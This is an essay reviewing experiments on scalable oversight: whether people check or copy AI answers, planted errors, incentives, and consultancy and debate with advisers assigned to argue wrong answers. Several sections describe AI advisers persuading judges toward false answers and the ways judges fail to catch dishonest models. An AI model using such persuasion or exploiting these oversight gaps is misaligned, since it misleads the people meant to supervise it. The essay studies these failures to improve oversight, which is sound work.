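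A more ordinary explanation is that harder questions drew longer conversations. Someone who checked the AI's answers carefully would also send more messages about hard questions than easy ones and still get more of the hard ones wrong, producing the same pattern as in the transcripts. The reanalysis reports no adjustment for question difficulty, so it can't rule this out.

The QuALITY results are weak evidence against this explanation, because those questions presumably varied in difficulty too. The five-minute limit may have stopped people from spending longer on the harder questions. But the number of messages varied about as much in the original QuALITY data as in the MMLU data.

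The transcripts also don't fit a pure know-or-defer strategy very well. A person following it sends no messages when she knows the answer and perhaps one or two when she doesn't, to paste in the question. Participants averaged more than four messages even on the questions they got right, so many of them were evidently trying to do more than copy. It is quite possible that they questioned the model at length and gained little from it, in which case know-or-defer would predict their scores even though they weren't following it.

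Every participant in a group answered the same questions, so a researcher with the data could also check whether people who talked to the model for longer did worse than others on the same question. This would control for the difficulty of the question but not for what each person already knew, so the researcher would also want each participant's answer from before the conversation.

### Two experiments with questions people couldn't answer

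Recchia and colleagues collected that in their own experiments. They chose subjects that few participants would know anything about: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar. Every question had two answer choices.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers had put every question to the model beforehand and gave each participant three that it had answered correctly and one that it hadn't. A participant who copied its earlier answers would therefore score exactly 75%. Participants made their own guess, talked to the model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They couldn't use the web, but they got the questioning techniques that Bowman's participants had recommended. Half of them first read two arguments written by the model, one for each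 answer.

Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model, so *k* was about 0.10 and know-or-defer would have scored 77.5%. Their final score was 71%. Those who had only the conversation scored 69%, significantly worse than the 75% the model scored alone. Those who had also read arguments for both sides scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

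They probably fell short of the simple know-or-defer strategy because they couldn't tell which answers they knew. On questions where they said they weren't just guessing, their first answers were right only 60% of the time. Each time they chose such an answer over the model's, they reduced their chance of being right from 75% to about 60%.

The total of 71% hides some real scrutiny, though. Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong, which makes 192 such questions, and participants got 72 of them right. *Confirmation bias*, in its extended version, sorts these 72 conversations by what happened:

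- In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, or pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both.
- In 20, the model simply gave the right answer this time.
- In 6, the participant learned nothing useful and was apparently lucky.
- In 4, the participant seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant, and was right by accident.
- In the last 2, one participant already knew the answer and another broke the rules by asking an outside source.

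But participants got roughly 100 of the 576 questions the model had answered correctly wrong. Compared with copying every model answer, they gained 72 correct answers and lost about 100. So a score below the model's doesn't show that nobody checked its answers.

People who had read arguments for both sides moved less towards the model's answer and were more often right when the model was wrong, so reading the arguments seems to have helped in those cases. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs repeating.

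Half the participants also knew that they could earn a £6 bonus, but knowing this made no significant difference. To award the bonus, the researchers had a model imitate each participant's way of questioning on 72 new questions, and paid if the model's accuracy rose from 75% to at least 85%. Nobody earned it, though one participant with unusually long conversations reached 84.9%. The researchers think the longer conversations gave the model more steps in which to correct itself. If so, the participant had found a way to get better answers from the model, which is a useful skill but a different one from judging the answers.

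The second experiment gave people much better conditions. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, paid them at least $840 each, and spread 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each option. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4 and gave new probabilities. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave their probabilities a third time. They knew that the AI's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The AI was again correct 75% of the time.

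Half of the participants also received a list of research questions, written by the same model, to help them test its answer. This group's final score was 73%, and the other group's was 74%. A person who skipped the research and copied GPT-4's answer would have scored 75% and saved about 16 hours.

For the twelve questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts in each field judged that only 39% of the suggestions in its lists would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In the first of two waves, the group with the lists did slightly but significantly worse than the group without (72% against 74%). In the second wave, people earned an extra $15 for nearly every correct answer and could stop early or carry on beyond 20 minutes. The difference between the groups disappeared, but they still scored only 75% and 74%.

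The scores in the group without lists also varied little, with a standard deviation of about four percentage points, or two questions. We would expect this if most people ended up with the model's answer most of the time, but it could also mean that everyone found the same questions difficult.

Another ten people answered the questions using only web search, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people who had the AI's answers, and two scored 50.0% and 58.3%.

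Applying the formula to these ten, people who can reach 73% by searching have a *k* of 0.46, and they would score 86.5% if they copied a 75% model on the rest. The people who had both the web and the model scored 74%. This suggests that seeing the model's answer first kept people from using much of what they could have found for themselves, but the group was small and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random. Someone who scores 73% by searching also may not know which of her answers are reliable, and the questions that misled GPT-4 may be the hardest to look up.

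### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

On the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong in the second experiment, participants moved towards its answer after reading it, as expected. The experiment's most worrying result is that, on average, they became even more confident in that answer after doing their research. This happened in both groups, and also in the second wave, where people lost money on every wrong answer.

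The participants' own accounts suggest how checking can increase trust in a wrong answer. Such an answer usually contains many true statements. An answer to a legal question might define hearsay correctly and name a real exception to the rule against it, but apply the exception to facts it doesn't cover. A participant who looks up the definition and the exception finds that the AI described both correctly, so she trusts the conclusion more, although the mistake is in how the AI applied the exception. Other participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. One wrote that they had understood too little to decide and so leaned towards the AI, which was usually correct.

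Finding nothing wrong is some evidence that an answer is right, but it is weak evidence if the search would probably have missed the error. Suppose a search finds nothing against a right answer 95% of the time and nothing against a wrong one 80% of the time. A person who starts at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, and finds nothing should move to

3 × 0.95/0.80 ≈ 3.6 to 1,

which is 78%. If she does find something, her odds should fall to 3 × 0.05/0.20, or 0.75 to 1, which is 43%. On wrong answers she will be at 78% four times out of five and at 43% the fifth time, an average of 71%. Her confidence in wrong answers has fallen from 75%, even though most of her searches failed.

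Someone who weighs evidence properly will sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer, but on average her confidence in wrong answers will fall. The participants instead became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Their confidence in its right answers rose more, so they weren't completely insensitive to the truth.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. That is reasonable, but there are other possible explanations. With only twelve questions, the web may happen to be misleading on several of them. Some people may also have trusted GPT-4 too little when they first read its answer, then adjusted their trust to match its true reliability. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could ask a second group to research the same questions without seeing any AI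 answer. If that group moved towards the truth on the same twelve questions, the AI's answer would be the likely cause of the rise. The ten web searchers were nearly such a group, but there were too few of them.

### Open consultancy as a baseline

These results matter for choosing the baseline that a new method of supervision should have to beat. Alignment researchers often compare their methods with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and a less knowledgeable judge decides whether to accept it. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter chooses the adviser's answer, usually with equal chances of it being right or wrong. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses the answer itself.

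The difference matters because copying the adviser scores 50% in assigned consultancy and *m* in open consultancy. Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time when it chooses its own answer, judges score 60% in assigned consultancy, and a new method brings them to 80%. That is 10 points below what they would score by accepting the adviser's own answers, yet the method would look like a great success if compared only with assigned consultancy.

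In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of consultancy with language models as judges. They warned that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the adviser must argue for the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, they found that the adviser convinced the judges as easily when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. They also noted that the chat experiment by Bowman's team was close to open consultancy, since the model gave whatever answer it favoured.

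Open consultancy also resembles ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the person overseeing a deployed model is often just deciding whether to accept its answer. *Confirmation bias* recommends open consultancy as a baseline partly for this reason. The researchers knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model as the adviser in which any method had done better. Their own two attempts failed, but they tried only simple methods and think that stronger ones, such as debate, may do better.

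They add that supervisors often know or can guess what a model would claim, even when nobody shows them its answer. For example, a supervisor judging whether a powerful model is honest about its aims knows in advance that it will probably claim to be trustworthy. She may already be inclined to agree because the model is so good at everything else. A method that works only when judges can't guess the model's answer might then fail.

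In open consultancy, an adviser that is right 95% of the time gives only about five wrong answers in 100 questions, too few to learn much about how people handle them. Assigned consultancy provides plenty of wrong answers, but the adviser is unnaturally bad. A researcher with the budget for both should therefore use open consultancy to decide whether a method is worth having, and study people's responses to wrong advice separately.

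### What other human-AI experiments have measured

Scalable oversight is a small field, and its experiments could be unrepresentative, but wider research on human-AI teams has found similar results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experimental studies from 2020 to 2023 and found that teams did, on average, 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better partner working alone. Teams did better than the human alone when the human was the better partner, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was.

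Most of the AI systems in those studies weren't generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, repeats the review for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI teams beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations but scored 0.35 below whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. Leaving out outlying experiments reduces that shortfall to 0.20.

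On average, then, these teams scored lower than they would have by copying the better partner. As in the experiment with 192 people, some of them probably overruled good advice. Others may have followed an AI that was worse than they were. Part of the shortfall could also be statistical, because when a researcher measures two partners with some error and picks the higher score, that score tends to be a little too high.

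The comparison with humans alone is much easier to pass. Teams gained more over humans alone when the AI was the stronger partner, as one would expect if people were copying it. They also gained more when the AI explained its answers, but this comparison can't show whether the explanations helped people judge the advice or persuaded them to accept it.

Only 54 experiments in the new analysis measured how well the AI did by itself, while 451 compared the team with humans alone. So for the great majority of experiments on working with generative AI, we can't tell whether the participants would have done better by copying the AI. The 54 may also differ from the rest in other ways, and the figures depend on an automated process that the researchers have checked only on small samples. Still, knowing how few experiments recorded the AI's own score is useful when reading any claim that AI "improved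 performance".

Teams tended to do better on both comparisons when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. This was another exploratory finding, but it is consistent with the DeepMind study, in which people judged only the sentences that the AI was unsure about. It also means that a team that beats its better partner may have done so by dividing the work well, as know-or-defer does.

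### Working out the baseline from the data

The know-or-defer formula is useful when a researcher has only the published averages. In her own experiment, she can get a better estimate by recording three things for every question: the participant's answer and confidence before seeing any advice, the AI's answer, and the team's final answer. She then uses the first two to build an imaginary team, which gives the participant's answer when participants said they were sure and the AI's answer otherwise. She should choose the confidence level that counts as "sure" before looking at the results, or she may pick whichever level suits her argument.

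This imaginary team never examines any advice. Its score, unlike the formula's, reflects hunches, overconfidence and shared knowledge, because it is calculated from the answers people actually gave. If the real team scores no higher, the researcher can't use its score as evidence that people scrutinized the advice. If it scores higher, she still has to rule out the possibility that people got better answers from the AI by asking differently. She can check this by recording the AI's last answer in each conversation and rescoring the imaginary team with those answers.

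## Planting errors and making it worthwhile to look for them

Copying a machine's answers and checking them carefully lead to different results mainly when the machine is wrong. An experimenter therefore needs wrong answers to tell the two apart, but a good machine produces few.

Suppose each participant answers 48 questions with help from a machine that gets 5% of them wrong. A participant sees 2.4 wrong answers on average, and about one in twelve sees none. If the machine is wrong half the time, each participant sees 24. The standard error on the share of wrong answers that one participant follows is then about 10 percentage points, compared with more than 30 at the 5% error rate.

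Pooling participants helps, since 100 people would see 240 wrong answers between them. But if everyone gets the same questions with the same advice, these are just the same two or three errors repeated 100 times, and the result depends heavily on how easy they were to spot.

### Where the wrong answers come from

The simplest choice is to use the machine's own mistakes. They are realistic, and the experimenter can truthfully tell participants how accurate the machine is. But machines tend to make mistakes on questions that people also find hard, and someone who misses these mistakes might have caught one in an easier question. An experimenter can increase the share of natural errors by choosing questions that the machine got wrong, as Recchia and colleagues did to reach one wrong answer in four, but participants still see right and wrong advice on different questions.

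Planting errors lets the experimenter give half of the participants right advice on a question and the other half wrong advice on the same question, so the difficulty is the same for both groups. The experimenter also decides how visible each error is and when it appears. An error among the first few questions may put people on their guard for the rest of the session, while a late one shows what they do after they have come to trust the machine. However, planted errors may not resemble the machine's real ones, and catching one that is too obvious shows only that the participant was paying some attention.

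A third option is to use a machine that nearly always fails at the chosen task. It supplies plenty of real errors but hardly any correct advice to compare them with, so a participant who distrusts computers and rejects everything would look like an excellent checker.

Surprisingly, people don't always stop trusting a machine that is wrong half the time, so the obvious problem with high error rates doesn't always arise.

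### Wrong half the time and still followed

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) planted errors in puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

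In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and another 238 could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation either way. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

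The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot changed people's minds, because the planted error was one that many people make without help. Participants who worked alone got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. Someone who had already thought of 10 cents before seeing the chatbot give that answer had her own reason for choosing it.

A better measure is how many right answers people lost because of the bad advice. On puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong, people with access to it scored 31.5%, which was 14.3 points lower than people working alone. They consulted it on 52.8% of those puzzles. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, they lost about 27 right answers in every 100 consultations (14.3 divided by 0.528). In most of the other cases where they followed wrong advice, they would probably have been wrong anyway. That loss is much smaller than 80%, but still large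 for errors that take a few seconds to check. The calculation is possible only because the experiment had a group without AI, which any study with tempting planted errors needs.

People with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without it (77% against 65%), and their confidence didn't fall significantly if they happened to get more wrong advice. Nobody had told them the error rate or which answers were right, and they had little chance to find out in seven puzzles. Their trust presumably came from using chatbots elsewhere. An experimenter can therefore use a high error rate in a short study without feedback, but in a study with 48 questions, more participants would probably notice it.

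### A machine that nearly always fails

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people across five experiments six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Few online texts mention such details, and the researchers chose the model, Step 3.5 Flash, because it got almost all of the questions wrong. Participants could decline to answer.

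When no money was at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. People also said they didn't know the answer less often when they had AI. In the first experiment, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 36% to 6%. In the last one, where the advice appeared without being requested, it fell from 35% to 1%.

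The drop in accuracy is the most informative of these results. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the group with AI would have got about 27% right without it. With it, people got roughly 18 questions in 100 wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

Whether delegation is sensible depends on what people know when they delegate. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that this model nearly always failed. The researchers also tried the questions on GPT-5.5 and two other leading models, which were often right on all but the hardest one, so someone used to those models had some reason to expect a good answer. And when there is no penalty for a wrong answer, passing on a chatbot's guess is no worse than saying "I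 don't know".

Three of the experiments tested whether money made a difference. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining, so they should answer only if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. Among people with AI, these incentives raised accuracy from 7–11% to 14–17%. In the two experiments where consulting the AI was optional, they also consulted it a little less often. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their capacity to do so.

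That seems right for the answers people recovered once money was involved, but most of the damage remained. In the experiment that reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with AI got 16% right, declined 8% and got the other 76% wrong. Under the payment rule, they lost an average of 6 cents a question, while people without AI lost about half a cent. Without feedback, people couldn't see that the AI was costing them money.

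Since the advice was almost never right, the study also can't show whether money made people more careful or only more suspicious. Shaw and Nave's third experiment could separate the two. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they hadn't simply become suspicious of everything. Because the experiment combined pay with feedback, it can't show how much each contributed.

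Even this improvement may have come mostly from participants being better at the puzzles. Every participant also attempted one puzzle without a chatbot. Those with pay and feedback got 64.2% of these right, but only 45.5% of the puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong. The other group got 42.4% and 30.7%. Bad advice therefore lowered scores by about 19 points with pay and feedback and 12 points without. These estimates are too rough to show that pay and feedback made the damage worse, but they give no sign of a reduction.

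### Recruiters with better and worse AI

With natural errors, an experimenter can vary the quality of the machine and tell participants how good it is. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua did this with 181 professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how good at maths each candidate really was.

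Some recruiters had no AI. Others had an algorithm that was right about 75% or 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that reported the truth. Software engineers had written the two imperfect algorithms for an earlier study. The recruiters read how accurate their AI was, practised on twelve applications with feedback, and then judged 32 without feedback. At 85% accuracy, about five of the AI's recommendations on those 32 would be wrong.

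Dell'Acqua expected the better AI to make people work less, and he built a small model to explain why. A worker gets 1 unit of value from a correct decision. She can guarantee one by doing the work herself, but the effort subtracts *C* from that value. She therefore works only when the machine's chance of error is greater than *C*. Suppose *C* is 0.10. If the machine has a 12% chance of error, she does the work and is always right. If a better machine has an 8% chance, she accepts its answer and is right 92% of the time. This gives her an average of 0.92 units, compared with 0.90 if she did the work, but her employer gets worse decisions. The model assumes that effort always leads to the right answer, which Dell'Acqua acknowledges is a simplification.

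He reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application and judged it less accurately than those with the worse AI. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking".

Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, is much less impressed. These are the shares of correct interview decisions he calculated from the paper's regression results, along with the algorithms' own accuracy.

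| | Algorithm alone | Recruiter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | | 72.3% |
| Worse AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The two groups with AI differ by one point. According to Collins, the worse AI's advantage was statistically significant only on a measure that also counted how confident the recruiters were, and barely so. Besides giving different percentages, the instructions said that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the worse one had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that the wording mattered more than the numbers, and he doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

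Collins's main objection is that a recruiter who accepted everything the better AI recommended would have scored 85%. The recruiters scored more than ten points less because they overruled it too often. He concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

Dell'Acqua is right if accuracy on such applications is all that matters. That would change if the recruiters were there to catch a rare failure, such as applicants who had learned to game the algorithm, but the experiment didn't include one. The experiment does support the claim that people put in less effort when a machine is better, which Dell'Acqua could see because he recorded time and clicks as well as decisions.

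### What a check is worth

Looking for errors takes time, and whether it pays is easy to calculate. Checking an answer is worthwhile only if

*e* × *c* × *R* > *C*,

where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* the chance that a check catches an error and leads to the right answer, *R* the reward for a right answer, and *C* the cost of the check.

If a machine is wrong 5% of the time, a participant who checks its answer has a 60% chance of catching any error, and the reward for each catch is one dollar, then a check earns 0.05 × 0.60 × $1, or 3 cents, on average. If each check takes 20 minutes, the participant earns 9 cents an hour.

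| Machine's error rate | Wrong answers in 48 questions | Value of one check | Value per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.4 | 3 cents | 9 cents |
| 25% | 12 | 15 cents | 45 cents |
| 50% | 24 | 30 cents | 90 cents |

Someone whose time is worth $15 an hour gives up $5 to make a 20-minute check. At a 5% error rate, the reward would have to be about $167 per question for checking to pay. Even these figures overstate the benefit of checking, because people who check also reject some right answers. If a participant wrongly rejects 2% of them, she loses 1.9 of the 3 cents she gains by checking. At 4%, she would earn more by copying.

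A participant who copies under these conditions may have fully understood the experiment. Her copying is weak evidence of whether she could have found the errors. Many people work harder than the pay justifies, out of curiosity or a sense of duty, but an experimenter shouldn't rely on that.

Raising the error rate makes checking more worthwhile and provides more data. But if participants know about the higher rate, the experiment measures how people treat an unreliable machine. The same person may well check a machine that is wrong half the time but copy the answers of one that is wrong one time in twenty.

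It is often better to shorten the checks, for example by showing the relevant passage next to the answer, and to pay extra for catching errors. Suppose participants earn $20 for each planted error they catch, and a check takes five minutes. If 5% of answers contain an error and a check has a 60% chance of catching it, participants earn an average of 60 cents per check, or $7.20 an hour on top of base pay. Over 48 questions, this costs the experimenter about $29 per participant. The experimenter also has to penalize participants for rejecting right answers, or they could reject everything and earn an average of $1 per question. With a $2 penalty for each right answer rejected, they would lose money by doing this.

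### Why rational people overrely, and what a bonus does

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, make a similar argument about people who could do better than the machine. Their model, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and IBM, gives a person two options. She can accept the AI's answer, which is right with probability *P*_AI, or solve the problem herself and be right with probability *P*_H. A right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving takes effort worth λ. She accepts the AI's answer if

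*P*_AI ≥ *P*_H − λ/(γ + β).

If effort didn't matter to her, she would accept the AI's answer only when the AI was at least as accurate as she was. With a reward of 6 cents, no penalty, and effort worth 1 cent to her, she would accept an AI that was up to 17 percentage points less accurate. A person who would be right 75% of the time should then accept the answer of an AI that is right 60% of the time, because she gives up 15 points of accuracy, worth 0.9 cents, to save effort worth 1 cent. Higher stakes shrink this effect.

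The proposed remedy is a bonus for people who solve a problem themselves and get it right. A bonus of λ/*P*_H, or 1.3 cents in this example, exactly makes up for the effort. In practice, nobody knows λ or *P*_H precisely, and both vary between people and problems.

The researchers tested bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or solved the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more for each image they solved themselves. The third also earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving images on which the AI had low confidence.

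| | Accepted the AI's answer | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, but accuracy barely changed. Holstein and colleagues report both changes in accuracy as highly significant, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in a group, a difference that small could normally easily arise by chance. The drop in acceptance is far too large to be due to chance.

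Some participants also gamed the bonus by choosing to solve an image themselves, then giving the answer the AI had already shown them. In the group with a bonus on every image, people chose to solve the image and matched the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Not all of this was copying, since people who solve more images themselves will agree with the AI more often anyway. But one participant wrote that when the AI backed up an answer they were fairly sure of, they would "take the additional bonus payment".

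A low acceptance rate is poor evidence of scrutiny if participants earn money for not accepting the AI's output. Paying for correct final answers or for errors caught is safer, because participants can't earn that money just by rejecting the output.

### Couldn't they find the errors, or didn't it pay to look?

An experiment shows inability only if people had good reason to look for an error, did look, and still missed it. The film experiments mostly don't meet that standard. People with AI abandoned answers that similar people produced from memory in a few seconds, so they had the ability to answer those questions. For the many films they had never seen, they couldn't have checked the advice without looking it up.

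When people had pay and feedback, they solved 64% of the puzzles alone but only 46% when bad advice was available. Inability can't explain that difference, but it may explain many of the failures when they worked alone. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice, which also suggests that some of the others couldn't see the mistake.

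In the image task, people went from accepting the AI's answer on half of the images to a fifth or less when the payment rule changed, so much of the copying was a response to pay. But the extra effort barely improved their accuracy, so paying them to look didn't make them much better at finding the AI's mistakes.

Of these studies, Dell'Acqua's experiment has the strongest evidence of an inability to spot errors, although it is best known as a study of inattention. The recruiters earned an hourly wage plus up to $20 for accuracy, and they did overrule the AI. But with the better algorithm, they would have scored about the same by reversing 15% of its recommendations at random. Recchia and colleagues' 20-minute research task also suggests inability, since participants looked for errors at length and still became more confident in wrong answers.

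An experimenter can separate errors people missed because they didn't look from errors they couldn't have found by adding a second group of similar people. This group gets the same answers, plenty of time, good pay for every error they find, and a warning that some of the answers are wrong. If they reject 60% of the wrong answers and the main group rejects 20%, the main group missed at least 40% because they didn't look, and another 40% were too hard for people like them to find. Both groups also need to be given some right answers, because anyone can find every error by rejecting everything.

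## Using advisers that may argue for the wrong answer

A planted error usually comes with at most a short explanation, so a participant who doubts it faces little pushback. An AI system trying to get its user to accept a wrong answer could choose which evidence to mention, answer objections, and keep arguing until the user gave in. To find out how people cope with that, an experimenter has to give them an adviser that deliberately argues for the wrong answer.

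Help in judging answers should move people only towards right answers. Suppose people's accuracy rises from 60% to 80% when they read an AI's explanations of correct medical answers, but falls to 40% when the same AI explains wrong ones. These people are accepting whatever answer the AI argues for. An experiment that used only correct answers would miss this, so an experimenter can have the same adviser argue for right answers in some cases and wrong ones in others.

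*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Quiz takers earned money for right answers and chatted with a persuader, either Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. On each question, the persuader had to defend a randomly assigned answer. The quiz takers knew only that the advice "may or may not be helpful". They followed Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%.

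Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders when arguing for either right or wrong answers, but its lead was larger for wrong ones. If exactly half of the arguments were for wrong answers, these rates mean that people got fewer questions right with Claude (about 71%) than with a human persuader (about 75%).

### Assigned consultancy

Assigned consultancy, in which the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, is a version of this test. If the judge follows right advice at a rate *a* and wrong advice at a rate *b*, her accuracy on two-choice questions is

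½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2.

Copying every answer (*a* = *b* = 1) scores 50%, and so does rejecting every answer. General distrust therefore doesn't look like skill, although it did with the chatbot that was nearly always wrong about films.

A judge who scores above 50% must therefore be doing more than copying the adviser, but she may only be using what she already knew. If she knows a share *k* of the answers and copies the adviser on the rest, she scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, the same as if she had worked alone and guessed the rest. Know-or-defer, which explained much of the earlier results, gives her no advantage here. If judges do better with the adviser than without it, they must have got something useful from the conversation.

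Making the adviser right half the time removes the reward for blind copying only when each question has two choices. On a four-choice question, that adviser is right twice as often as a random guess, so a judge who knows nothing should copy it. To remove the reward, the experimenter would have to make the adviser right only a quarter of the time.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced assigned consultancy as a worst case of how developers train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to give answers that sound right, whether or not they are true.

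The 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, took turns as consultants and judges. The questions came from the hard part of QuALITY, the short-story dataset that Bowman's team used. Only the consultant could read the story, but the consultant could show the judge short quotations from it, which the software certified as genuine. Since the stories were fictional and fairly obscure, nearly all judges started by giving each answer a probability close to 50%.

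Judges advised by human consultants were right 74% of the time, and consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 80% of the time, and they did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could tell GPT-4 was defending the wrong answer when they caught it in a clumsy lie, but could never fully rule out that it was lying when it was honest. The higher accuracy with GPT-4 was probably due more to its poor lying than to the judges' skill.

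The accuracy figures also hide how overconfident some judges were. Each judge gave a probability for her answer and scored log₂ of the probability she had put on the right one, minus a small penalty for long sessions. Saying 50% earns −1. A judge who always says 95% and is right 74% of the time earns

0.74 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.26 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ −1.18,

which is worse than a coin flip, because being confidently wrong costs so much. Judges with human consultants averaged −1.24, and the length penalty explains at most about 0.2 of that. They picked the right answer three times out of four, but anyone who relied on their stated probabilities would have done no better than by assuming even odds every time.

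### Adding an opponent

Suppose a consultant has to defend the claim that a character in a story is loyal. He quotes the character's promise to a friend and leaves out the later page where the character breaks it. The judge can ask for more quotations, but she has to guess that something is missing. Michael and colleagues found that in about half of the cases where judges with human consultants went wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

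Debate adds a second expert who defends the other answer and has a strong incentive to quote evidence the first leaves out. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. In the version Michael's team used, each debater writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge then comments or asks questions, the debaters reply in turn, and this continues until the judge ends the debate.

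Blind deference is harder when two debaters argue for opposite answers, because the judge has no single answer to copy. She can still pick whichever debater writes better, but her accuracy will average above 50% only if the better writer tends to be right.

Judges were right 84% of the time with human debates, ten points more than with human consultants (p = 0.04), and needed fewer rounds. With GPT-4 in both roles, there was no clear difference (78% for debate and 80% for consultancy). The two human conditions aren't fully comparable, because the team started collecting debates in February 2023 and added consultancy only in June, when a somewhat different set of people was taking part. The researchers ran several checks for this.

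Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got clearer results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used similar questions and certified quotations. GPT-4-Turbo wrote up to 16 drafts of each argument, and the researchers used the one that another model rated most convincing. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. To the researchers' surprise, judges who only read a finished debate did as well as those who could question the debaters.

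They also varied how persuasive the advisers were, this time with language models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. When judges heard only one side, greater persuasiveness helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one.

These are good results for debate, but people might have done better by copying the model's own answers. When Khan and colleagues gave a language model the full stories, it answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, while people judging debates reached 88%. Debate is useful if the model might be lying, and assigned consultancy is a fair baseline in that case. But beating that baseline doesn't show that debate improves on asking a model for its best answer.

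Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with language models instead of people as judges. Debate again beat assigned consultancy, but on questions where the debaters had no hidden text to quote from, it did only about as well as letting the judge answer directly. Compared with debate, open consultancy made judges slightly more accurate when the adviser had chosen the right answer and much less accurate when it hadn't.

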